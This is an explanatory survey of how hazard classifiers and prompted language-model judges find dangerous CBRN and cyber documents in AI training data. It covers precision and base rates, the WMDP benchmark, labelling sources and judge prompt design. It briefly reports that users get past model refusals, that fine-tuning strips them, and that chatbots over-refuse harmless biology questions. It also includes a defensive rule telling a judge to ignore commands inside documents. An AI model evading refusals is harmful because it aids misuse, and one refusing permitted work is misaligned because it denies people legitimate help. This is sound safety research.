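# Classifiers and language-model judges for finding hazardous documents in AI training data

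## The task and how success is measured

A hazard classifier is a program that reads a document and estimates how likely it is to contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. AI developers use these programs to clean the text from which large language models learn. A model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, a very large collection of web pages, computer code and scientific writing. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in this text, which they measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from 245 billion web pages, keeping 97 billion after removing exact copies, and training on 23.8 trillion tokens of web text, code and papers. After pretraining, many developers add a shorter phase called annealing or midtraining, which uses text with a larger share of high-quality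 and specialist material.

### Why remove anything

Developers usually guard against misuse by training the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, explains why this may not be enough. Users keep finding prompts that get past refusals, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set by training), anyone can train the model further until it stops refusing. Developers can also try "unlearning", which alters a finished model to remove particular knowledge. But Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, point out that unlearning often leaves some of the knowledge in place or damages other abilities. Removing hazardous documents before training leaves less knowledge to suppress afterward.

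The best-known public test of filtering is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post. They trained models from scratch with and without documents on risky biology. They then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and those models still scored lower on exam questions about it than the unfiltered one. In *DETER*'s (2026) experiments with medical text, however, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The two results are hard to compare because *DETER* measured how well models predict text, not how they score on exams, and trained them on far less data. Filtering seems to slow down someone trying to put the knowledge back, but how much is still in dispute. O'Brien and colleagues also found that it does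 little against a user who pastes the dangerous document into the prompt.

### From text to score to decision

The classifier gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold in advance and either removes documents that score above it or sends them for a closer check. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents, but also more harmless ones.

A classifier's score can't be read as a probability and means little outside that classifier, so comparing two filters' thresholds doesn't show which filter is stricter. For example, Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939, while O'Brien and colleagues settled on 0.0105, which removed about 5% of their annealing data.

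### The families of detector

The simplest detectors match words. O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Chen and colleagues listed names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and scored each document by how densely those names occurred. Matching runs on ordinary processors and works on texts of any length, but it ignores context. The O'Brien blocklist includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in many harmless papers. Results also vary widely with how strict the list is. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes three levels of keyword filter, which removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of the same collection of coronavirus papers.

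Bag-of-words models learn from labelled examples which words go with which label. The standard one, fastText, gives each word a short list of numbers, which it adjusts during training. It averages these lists over the whole document and turns the average into a score. Chen and colleagues used a version that also looks at pairs of neighbouring words. It ignores word order beyond those pairs, hence the "bag". These models also have no fixed limit on document length, and Chen and colleagues say theirs takes orders of magnitude less compute than a small language model.

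FastText needs little compute but gives up some accuracy. Reflection AI trained it and a stronger small classifier on the same labels, to recognise good writing rather than hazards. On ordinary web pages, fastText reached an AUC of 0.850 and the stronger classifier 0.949. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen page worth keeping above a randomly chosen page worth dropping, so guessing scores 0.5.

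Encoder models represent each word using the words on both sides of it, so "culture" is represented differently in a laboratory protocol than in a museum guide. Google introduced the first famous encoder, BERT, in 2018. It can read only 512 tokens at once, as *GovRelBench* (2025) notes, which is less than a page of print. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) presents ModernBERT, which reads 8,192 tokens, enough for a short scientific paper. These models are small by current standards, with roughly 100 million to 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). O'Brien and colleagues tried BERT and a scientific variant of it before choosing the larger ModernBERT, which they suspect worked better because of its longer reading window. Documents longer than that window have to be split into chunks.

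A prompted judge needs no training for the task. The developer writes a description of what counts as hazardous and prompts a large language model to apply it to each document. O'Brien and colleagues labelled a sample of web pages with Llama 3.3, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, well over a hundred times the size of ModernBERT. Large models can also process far more text at once. Reflection AI's Beam has a limit of a million tokens, or several books. The obstacle is cost. Chen and colleagues got their best test score from a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet but judged it too expensive to run over a whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller language model that they had trained on labelled examples. It falls between an encoder and a prompted judge in size and price.

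One more method from the same report fits none of these families. The researchers compared how well a model specialised in harmful CBRN text and an ordinary model predicted a given document. If the specialised model did much better, the document probably resembled that model's training data, so they labelled it harmful.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a hazardous document (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Four measures describe how often this happens:

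- **Recall** is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags. It sounds like the opposite of precision but has a different denominator.
- **The F1 score** combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, their harmonic mean 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It stays close to the lower of the two.

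What ties these together is the base rate, the share of all documents that are hazardous. Take a corpus of a million documents of which 100 are hazardous, and a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 99 of the 100 hazardous documents. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. That makes about 10,100 flagged documents, of which 99 are hazardous, so precision is about 1%. Here is the same classifier on a balanced test, where half the documents are hazardous:

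| | Balanced test | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hazardous | 500 | 100 |
| Hazardous and flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Harmless but flagged | 5 | 9,999 |
| Recall | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | about 1% |
| F1 score | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The classifier is no worse in the second column. It simply has far more harmless documents on which to go wrong. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

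precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When the base rate *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate *f*. To reach 50% precision in the example, the classifier could flag only about one harmless document in 10,000. Reflection AI reports a false-positive rate six times as high, 0.06%, for a detector of garbled text in scanned pages, which is a far more mechanical job than judging whether chemistry is dangerous. At the example's base rate, 0.06% would mean about 600 false alarms and a precision of 14%. A test with a few hundred harmless documents cannot measure error rates this low, because a good classifier and a mediocre one might both flag none of them.

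*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the principle that precision depends on the base rate to 1980 work on the "base-rate fallacy". It adds that AUC-type measures do not change with the base rate. AUC is therefore useful for comparing classifiers, but not for predicting how much harmless text a filter will discard.

Test sets for hazard classifiers nonetheless contain a much higher proportion of hazardous documents than the web does, because developers need enough hazardous examples to train and test the classifier. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes HarmFormer, a classifier for harmful web pages. Its developers deliberately left out many of the safe pages to balance their data, and its F1 score of 85% comes from a test set drawn from that mixture. In O'Brien and colleagues' test set, 10,809 of 30,330 documents (36%) were of the kind they wanted to remove.

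The harmless documents in a test may also be harder or easier to tell apart from hazardous ones than those in the corpus, a difference the formula doesn't show. On a test like the one just described, the O'Brien blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision, which implies that it flagged roughly 70% of the harmless documents. Yet it flagged only 8.4% of the documents in the pretraining corpus. The harmless test documents were largely biology papers and web pages that the blocklist had already picked out, while most of the web has nothing to do with biology. So a false-positive rate measured on one mixture of text does not apply to another either.

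How much low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged documents. If the developer deletes them, a 1% false-positive rate removes about 1% of the corpus, which may be acceptable. EleutherAI saw little harm on most general benchmarks after removing close to a tenth of its data, and came to think that filtering too little is the more common danger. But the losses are uneven. When Chen and colleagues filtered aggressively, the model's performance fell most in chemistry and biology, because harmless text in those fields looks most like the hazardous text. If each flagged document instead goes to an expensive judge or a human expert, finding 99 hazardous documents means paying for 10,100 readings.

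Misses are harder to find. In the example, the one hazardous document the classifier missed is among nearly 990,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly not include it.

The figure of 100 in a million is only an illustration. The true base rate depends on how broadly one defines "hazardous". *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological questions, is based on the view that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge bears on catastrophic misuse, and that a much larger body of related research has both good and bad uses.

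### WMDP and proxy knowledge

To tell whether a filter worked, researchers also need to measure what the trained model knows. Most of the public work uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its questions are multiple choice with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. *ICCU* (2026) reports that the published version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. An earlier version had 4,157. According to the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers cut some questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse.

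A public test of real weapons knowledge would help the people it is meant to guard against, so Li and colleagues tested "proxy" knowledge, which is expert material that is a precursor to the dangerous kind, closely related to it, or one component of it. No question is supposed to be dangerous in itself. Specialists wrote the questions from scenarios of how an attacker might proceed, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed whatever the experts considered sensitive. The main benefit is that researchers can publish their data, filters and results, which they could hardly do with a test of real weapons knowledge.

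The benchmark comes with collections of documents, which matter as much to filter builders as the questions do. They are called "forget" and "retain" sets, after the aim of unlearning, which is to make a model forget one body of text and retain another. For biology, the forget set holds 24,453 scientific papers, including those Li and colleagues used to write the questions. The retain set holds 66,360 papers on general biology, chosen partly by excluding papers that contain certain keywords. For the cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept those that a language model scored at least 9 out of 10 for offensive technical detail. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists about 1,000 documents in that set. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh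 the damage to the model's general ability.

There is one direct test of whether proxy knowledge is a good stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP because they were too sensitive, and used them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This result supports using WMDP to measure what a model knows. It is weaker evidence about filters, since a classifier that recognises virology papers may not recognise a short, informal set of instructions. Proxy knowledge is also presumably much more common than dangerous knowledge, so high precision is easier to reach on the public version of the task than on the real one.

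The questions themselves have weaknesses. *Token Buncher* (2025) points out that many of them cover benign specialist knowledge, such as methods for screening DNA orders, which is a safety measure. Others can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. Three language models that saw only the answer options all chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, so the researchers also reported results on the remaining 868.

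Li and colleagues stress that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than facts. A low score is more informative. Many open models now score high. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86% on biology for both Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The models in the filtering experiments had much lower scores even before filtering. The unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 53% on the biology questions, and the one in Chen and colleagues' main result scored 33.7% on their WMDP-based CBRN test. Filtering lowered that 33.7% to 30.8%, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above what guessing would earn.

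## Where the labels come from

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels it trains on, including the mistakes. Filters meant for the same harm can therefore remove quite different text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven existing filters on the same web samples. One list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mention Western women, and another removed 0.5%.

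Builders of hazard classifiers get their labels in four ways. Experts can pick out whole collections of documents or label documents one at a time. A large language model can also label individual documents, or it can write hazardous and harmless ones on request.

### The labelled set in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained their ModernBERT filter on 198,184 documents. "Hazardous" here means that a document contains proxy knowledge about biological threats.

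| Source | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-selected papers | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten versions of papers | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web documents with labels from Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

The papers come from the WMDP collections. A paper counts as hazardous because it belongs to the biology forget set, not because anyone graded it for danger. Labelling by origin takes almost no work once the collection exists, but the labels are only as good as the collection's match to the knowledge a developer wants to remove.

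*SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, tests that match by searching the forget set for the longer words in each correct WMDP answer. At least one of those words appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. Both figures are upper limits, because a shared word can be coincidental. Four of the five cybersecurity matches inspected were coincidences, such as "special" turning up inside "specially". The paper estimates that the documents could teach the answers to only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches is a tiny sample, but a filter that looks for text like the cybersecurity forget set would probably leave much of the tested knowledge in place. The biology forget set appears to cover its questions much better.

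Most of the harmless papers are general biology. The rest cover economics, physics, chemistry, law and offensive cybersecurity, and come from collections that Li and colleagues had assembled for unlearning experiments. O'Brien and colleagues added them to make the data more varied. They give the classifier examples of dense technical writing unrelated to biological threats, so that it does not treat technical prose as a warning sign. But because the cybersecurity papers are labeled "harmless", the classifier is also trained to let through text about attacking computer systems, which makes it unsuitable as a general hazard filter.

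Scientific papers make up nearly all of the WMDP collections, but the same knowledge could appear online in a news article, a lecture transcript or an exam, where a classifier trained only on papers may miss it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.3 70B judge about 75,000 web documents, using a prompt they had tuned on their validation data. They drew these documents from those their blocklist had flagged, which are the only ones the classifier processes in their two-stage pipeline. A random sample of the web would have contained very few hazardous examples.

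Llama marked 8,538 of the 74,865 documents (11%) as hazardous, counting those set aside for validation and testing. By Llama's judgment, almost nine in ten of the blocklist's flags on ordinary web text are therefore false alarms. The blocklist flags 8.4% of the pretraining corpus. If the sample was typical and the blocklist misses little, a rough estimate is that about 1% of all documents in the corpus (11% of 8.4%) contain this kind of proxy knowledge.

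The rewritten versions are the largest source of hazardous examples. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the general biology papers. Each version has the same label as its source paper, even if the rewriting dropped the details that made the paper hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues kept all versions of a paper together in the training, validation or test set. If they had put the lecture version of a paper in the training set and the exam version in the test set, the classifier could have classified the exam correctly by remembering that paper's virus strains and findings. Its test score would have gone up without any improvement on documents it had never seen.

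Even when the data is split by source, a classifier could gain accuracy just by detecting that a text reads like a Llama rewrite. The researchers rewrote all the hazardous papers but only some of the harmless ones, so 71% of the rewritten texts in the training set are hazardous, compared with 11% of the web documents. The test set has a similar skew, with 58% of its rewritten texts hazardous, so a good test score would not rule out this shortcut. No web document in the test set has a human label, so the score on web text measures agreement with Llama.

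### Hard negatives and class balance

A hard negative is a harmless document that closely resembles a hazardous one. For a biology filter, the typical hard negative is ordinary virology, such as a survey of influenza strains or a vaccine trial, which shares most of its vocabulary with research on making a virus more dangerous. If the harmless training examples are all about plant genetics and contract law, the classifier can separate the two classes by topic alone, and it will then remove all virology documents, including the harmless ones.

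The WMDP papers have this problem because the keyword rule that kept hazardous topics out of the general biology set also kept out harmless papers that use the same words. The flagged web documents partly make up for this. All 53,051 that Llama judged harmless contain at least two blocklist terms, so the classifier has to use something other than those terms to classify them correctly.

Hard negatives are easy to find in biology. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, searched PubMed for papers that mention "gain of function", a phrase many people associate with making viruses more dangerous. They found 20,099. About 73% concerned mutations in mostly human genes and mentioned no microbe. Only 145 appeared to be about dangerous research, many of them reviews or policy articles, and only 15 reported experiments of that kind. Searching for the phrase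 would also miss most of the 62 papers the researchers collected in which a gene from one microbe gave another some harmful ability, because only 12 of them used it in the title or abstract.

For *BioTIER*, experts deliberately wrote hard negatives. Of the 24 themes in its harmless set, 10 are "close-to-boundary", meaning they contain basic or widely known questions about risky subjects. The two chatbots that most often refused harmless questions did so mainly on these themes. The benchmark consists of prompts, so it can't directly test a document filter, but a filter's false alarms probably cluster around the same themes.

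Class balance, the ratio of hazardous to harmless examples, can also cause problems. If one training document in a hundred is hazardous, a classifier can reach 99% accuracy by never flagging anything. Developers usually raise the hazardous share, which is 34% in the Deep Ignorance set. They can also keep the mixture as it is and give errors on rare labels more weight during training. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) do this in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* for a classifier that matches software flaws to the attack methods they enable.

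Training on a mixture with a higher share of hazardous documents raises a classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier's scores were accurate probabilities on the Deep Ignorance training set. Among flagged web documents, of which 11% are hazardous, a document with a score of 0.5 would have only about a 20% chance of being hazardous. Across the whole corpus, at a base rate of 1%, the chance would be under 2%. These estimates optimistically assume that the hazardous and harmless documents in the training set look the same as those the classifier is later applied to. A threshold that works well on the training mixture may therefore work poorly on the corpus.

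### How far experts agree

Someone has to read ordinary web pages to label them, because they can't be chosen in bulk as papers can. For TTP-Eval, the test set in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, two specialists at Microsoft labelled 491 pages as "safe", "topical" (discussing a harm neutrally) or "toxic" (promoting the harm). The test set covers hate and violence, misinformation and other ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm, but not CBRN weapons.

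The way the team chose the pages limits what the test can measure. They prompted GPT-4o to pick out anything remotely related to these harms from a million random pages, which left about 50,000, and drew most of the 491 test pages from those. A harmful page that GPT-4o missed had little chance of getting into the test. Some categories are also very small. For example, only 12 pages are toxic for self-harm, so one page changes recall in that category by about eight percentage points.

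The specialists worked independently and then discussed the pages on which they differed. Their agreement before any such discussion is usually summarised by a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.77 here. Alpha compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree if someone dealt out the same labels at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

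An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.77, the expert annotators disagree 23% as often as they would by chance. The share of documents they disagree on depends on what fraction is hazardous. With two labels and half the documents hazardous, chance disagreement is 50%, so they disagree on about 11.5% of documents. If one document in ten is hazardous, chance disagreement is 18%, and they disagree on about 4%.

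Alpha also gives a rough idea of how well any classifier can do. Treat one expert as a classifier and score those labels against the other expert's. If both call the same share *p* of documents hazardous, the F1 score works out to

F1 = α + *p*(1 − α).

With an alpha of 0.77, this gives 0.89 when half the documents are hazardous and 0.79 when a tenth are. The figure falls towards alpha as hazardous documents get rarer. At most about a third of the pages in TTP-Eval are toxic, which gives roughly 0.85 if the reported alpha applies to a plain toxic-or-not label. The paper's best prompted judge scored 0.83, so by this measure it already agrees with the labels about as well as one specialist would agree with another, and this test could not detect much further improvement from better prompting.

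A classifier's score can exceed the level of agreement among experts. When experts settle their differences, or when several vote, some individual mistakes cancel out, so a classifier can match the combined label better than any one expert does. But a score far above the experts' own agreement is suspicious. The test may contain few borderline documents, or the classifier may have picked up the annotators' habits.

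The little evidence there is suggests that experts on weapons would not agree more. Godbold and colleagues had three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, judge whether 22 virology papers met the US government's criteria for dangerous research. All three said yes to nine papers and no to six, and they split on the other seven, which gives an alpha of about 0.57. Two of the reviewers saw the first one's verdict before giving their own, so independent judgments might have differed more. One paper appears in the results twice, with three votes for "dangerous" in one place and two in the other.

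These papers were chosen to be difficult, so the figure would be higher on a random sample of biology papers. Some of the disagreement is about what the question means. In one case that split the reviewers, the modified virus did not suppress the immune response, but the scientists who made it had apparently expected it to. A reviewer has to decide whether the expectation or the result counts. Someone labelling training data would instead ask whether the text would help a person do harm.

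Experts also disagree about cybersecurity labels. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) asked three security experts to grade 430 requests for a demonstration of a software flaw, using a four-point scale of how close the answer would bring someone to a usable attack. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.615. Two experts gave the same grade 52.5% of the time, but they agreed on whether a request was "safe" or "risky" 82.4% of the time. A yes-or-no label leaves out much of the disagreement, which may be fine for a filter with only two options.

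The same researchers also checked the grades by experiment. They gave AI agents working demonstrations and measured how often the agents could turn them into attacks. At the highest grade, one model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with the demonstration and 15 without it. Almost no one does the equivalent for training documents, which would be to train a model on them and see what it learned.

Expert reading is also slow. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of whether AI models help people plan attacks, researchers recruited 46 technical specialists and 32 with operational experience. Each plan received four to six evaluations. At four readings per document, labeling the Deep Ignorance training set would take almost 800,000 readings.

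### Labels from a large model

A model can label 75,000 documents without a panel of specialists. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the labels that experts, other human coders and several language models gave to texts from earlier studies. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and disagreed much more often where the models disagreed. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the texts and the labelling rules, whether a person or a model applies them.

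Scarce experts could therefore review mainly the cases on which models disagree, as people do in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026). Those reviewers don't see the models' answers, which avoids the kind of influence that the first reviewer may have had in the virology study.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence that a label is right. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), an expert rechecked 300 human labels on suicide records. Where Llama-3-70B had disagreed with the original label, the expert sided with the model 38% of the time. Where the two had agreed, the expert still found both wrong in 13% of cases, and a review of disagreements alone would have missed these errors.

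Models may also label text more like beginners than experts. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moral language in text, experts found the target feature in 38% of passages, while student assistants found it in 23–24%. The models' labels were closer to the students'. If the same happened with weapons text, a model would miss cases that only a specialist would recognise. No published comparison settles this for CBRN documents.

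Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tested whether model labels can extend a small expert set. They started with 1,207 software flaws labelled by professional analysts and had a language model label up to 984 more. The model's agreement with the analysts was only about 0.39. The extra data did not reliably improve the classifier at any size, and the largest addition made it worse on rare attack methods, while adding more expert examples improved every measure. This was their third attempt. The first, a single training run, had suggested that the added labels did harm, and the second, an average of five runs, had suggested that they helped. Both findings were artefacts of choosing the best version of each classifier on the same small test set used to score it. Their task has dozens of overlapping labels, so a plain hazardous-or-harmless decision should be easier for a model.

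*Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that its team accepted a batch of model labels for subject and quality only when more than 95% matched manual labels. This rule would be too weak for a rare hazard. If one document in a hundred is hazardous, a model that labels every document harmless is right 99% of the time. A useful check has to measure accuracy on the hazardous documents separately.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) flipped labels at random and found that filtering is highly sensitive to such noise. Document classifiers also generalised poorly from low-quality labels, though token classifiers generalised well. Real labelling errors are rarely random, which can make them worse. The prompted judge in *Towards Safer Pretraining* made mistakes on news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. The team trained HarmFormer on the judge's labels, and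 most of HarmFormer's false alarms were also news reports. HarmFormer's test labels came from the same prompt, so any mistake it copied from the judge was scored as correct.

### Documents written to order

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their CBRN classifiers on, so they had a model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. A version of the same model without the usual training to refuse wrote the hazardous ones by answering WMDP questions.

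This method gives clean labels in any quantity, because the developer knows what each document is for. It also lets a company test for material that it would rather not collect. But the two classes also come from different exams and from two versions of a model, which may write differently, so a classifier can tell them apart by something other than hazard. Exam answers also look little like forum posts or scanned manuals. Chen and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why the classifier that scored best on their synthetic test did not improve the filter when they added it as a second step.

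The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because WMDP questions were both the basis for the hazardous test documents and the measure of what the filtered models had learned. The Deep Ignorance set has a similar overlap, since its hazardous papers include the ones behind the WMDP questions. A filter built this way will look more effective on WMDP than on hazardous knowledge that WMDP leaves out.

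Chen and colleagues also checked precision, though not recall, on real data by reading samples of the text their classifiers had flagged. The samples matched what the researchers wanted to remove.

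## Prompting a large language model to judge documents

Because a prompted judge needs no training set, a developer can look for a new hazard as soon as someone has defined it in writing. To change the definition later, the developer edits the instructions instead of collecting new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presents two models built for this purpose, recommends the approach when harms are new or changing, when they are too subtle for a small classifier, or when developers have few examples. A judge can also generate reasons for its verdict, which helps people trace its mistakes.

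### The parts of a prompt

Here is a short prompt for a harmless task, finding documents that teach people to bake bread:

```
Label the document by how much it would help someone bake bread.

Level 0: It is not about bread.
Level 1: It is about bread but would not help anyone bake it.
         Restaurant reviews, history and diet advice belong here.
Level 2: It gives directions a reader could follow, such as
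         quantities, rising times or oven temperatures.
If you are unsure between two levels, choose the higher one.

Examples:
"The bakery on Mill Street sells a fine rye loaf."       Level 1
"Rest the dough for two hours, then bake it at 230 C."   Level 2

The prompt can tell the judge model to treat the document only as material to label and to ignore any commands in it. It can then ask the model to name, in one sentence, the passage that decided the level, and to finish with a line that reads "Level: " and the number.

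Document: (the text goes here)
```

The most important part of a judge's prompt is the definition of what it should flag. Park, Kim and Shim (2026) tested this in *PolicyGuard*, using a judge that stops programmers from pasting passwords and confidential information into AI coding tools. With a prompt of about 1,200 tokens containing definitions, decision rules and 12 examples, the judge labelled 96.8% of 927 test texts correctly. With a single line naming the possible verdicts, it got 64.6% right. Padding the short prompt with irrelevant text to the length of the full one gave 61.4%, so the gain came from what the definitions contained. Putting the full prompt's content into JSON, a format for structured data, lowered accuracy to 90.7% but also reduced false alarms. The researchers generated many of the test texts from templates, and real web pages are messier.

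Definitions can be much longer. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) spent about two weeks on an 8,000-word rubric for labelling documents by 18 properties, including safety. The rubric lists the permitted values for each property, with examples and rules for choosing between neighbouring values. When they gave some general-purpose models a summary of about 800 tokens instead, those models consistently did worse.

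The next choice is between a yes-or-no question and graded levels. O'Brien and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 a yes-or-no question. Their prompt includes an unpublished list of kinds of biological knowledge, and a document that matches any one of them counts as hazardous. The prompt also tells the model to count borderline documents as hazardous and to lean toward "hazardous" for technical text about COVID. These rules trade precision for recall, much as a lower threshold does. But if the developer later wants a stricter or looser filter, they have to run the judge on every document again.

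Graded levels leave that decision open. The bread filter could remove only level 2, or levels 1 and 2. *BioTIER* grades biology in a similar way. It proposes excluding its narrowest tier, which holds the highest-risk topics, from training data. A broader tier covers research with notable potential for misuse, which *BioTIER* considers suitable for restricted models that only legitimate scientists can use.

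Including examples in the prompt raises the cost of judging each document and doesn't always help. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) built a training corpus limited to elementary-school material. Their judge had to recognise text that was too advanced, a task similar to recognising hazardous text. Adding two labelled examples for each of four school levels roughly doubled the cost without improving accuracy.

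### Reasoning, scores and output format

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict usually makes it more accurate, but it can make the judge worse at filtering when few false alarms are allowed. Just before a model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. A developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and flag texts that score above a threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this method on chatbot prompts and replies, with and without reasoning. They set each threshold so that the judge flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

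Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the score of a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. No threshold can separate mistakes from correct verdicts when both score equally high, which is a problem for corpus filters because they need very low false-positive rates. Combining the scores with and without reasoning recovered the strengths of each mode, but requires running the judge twice.

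Asking the model how confident it is works badly. Chegini and colleagues found that filtering by stated confidence caught nothing on several of the datasets at a 1% false-positive rate. Li, Zeller and colleagues also found stated confidence unreliable, and giving confident votes more weight did not improve their results.

A program has to read the verdict, so the format must be exact. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used judges to compare chatbot answers, and at first the software could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts. Ayyagari then used a setting that forces the model to answer in a fixed structure. Idahl and colleagues restrict their own models in the same way so that every reply is valid.

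Without such a restriction, the developer needs a rule for unreadable replies. Park and colleagues block the text when a reply is unreadable, which is sensible for a password checker. If a tenth of the replies from a model judging a corpus were unreadable, the same rule would delete about a tenth of the harmless documents.

### Tuning the prompt

Even without a training set, a developer needs some labelled documents to find the prompt's errors and others to test the final version. Park and colleagues ran the first draft of their prompt on a validation set, sorted the errors and added rules to fix them. They added ten lines in about 15 minutes, then froze the prompt and ran it once on the test set.

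Software can rewrite a judge's prompts. Li, Zeller and colleagues started with three prompts, one each on language difficulty, context and school subjects. The program OpenEvolve had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each prompt over 50 rounds, and scored the versions by their precision on labelled documents. The researchers also tuned a single combined prompt with GEPA, an optimiser in the DSPy toolkit, in which GPT-5 reviewed the results and suggested changes. The final label was a majority vote of the original prompts and the two tuned setups. Ties went to the higher school level, because keeping text that was too advanced was the worse mistake.

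None of these setups was clearly more accurate than the others, but the tuned ones were cheaper. They cost 0.14 cents per document with OpenEvolve and 0.17 with GEPA, compared with 0.35 for the original prompts. Automatic tuning may help more when the original prompt is poor. The researchers had based theirs on published school standards, and hazard definitions rarely start out that precise.

### A judge for web pages

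The Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP), from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, instructs GPT-4o to judge whole web pages and separate toxic pages from topical ones. The team also wrote a less precise, high-recall prompt for GPT-4o, which they used to narrow a million random pages to about 50,000. Most of the TTP-Eval test set came from those 50,000 pages.

The team tested the high-recall prompt on about 200 pages found through search engines, and it missed none. Even if those pages were typical of the web, the true miss rate could still be about 1.5%. The team later ran TTP on a million pages from Common Crawl, the same public web archive, and it labelled 4.1% toxic and 3.4% topical. Unless many pages got both labels, the total is more than the 5% that the high-recall prompt had let through, so either that prompt missed many relevant pages or TTP flags many irrelevant ones.

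TTP's F1 score of 0.83 on TTP-Eval is for toxic content of any kind. Scores for single harms ranged from 0.67 for hate and violence to 0.88 for sexual content. The overall score can be higher than most of these because a toxic page flagged for the wrong harm still counts as correctly flagged. The overall score may also be slightly inflated, since the team describes improving the prompt on this test set, although they also mention a separate development set. TTP scored 0.80 on a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI.

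The team also gave the same prompt to other models, and compared them with Perspective API, an existing tool for scoring toxic comments:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP with GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| TTP with Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| TTP with Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| TTP with a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
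| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

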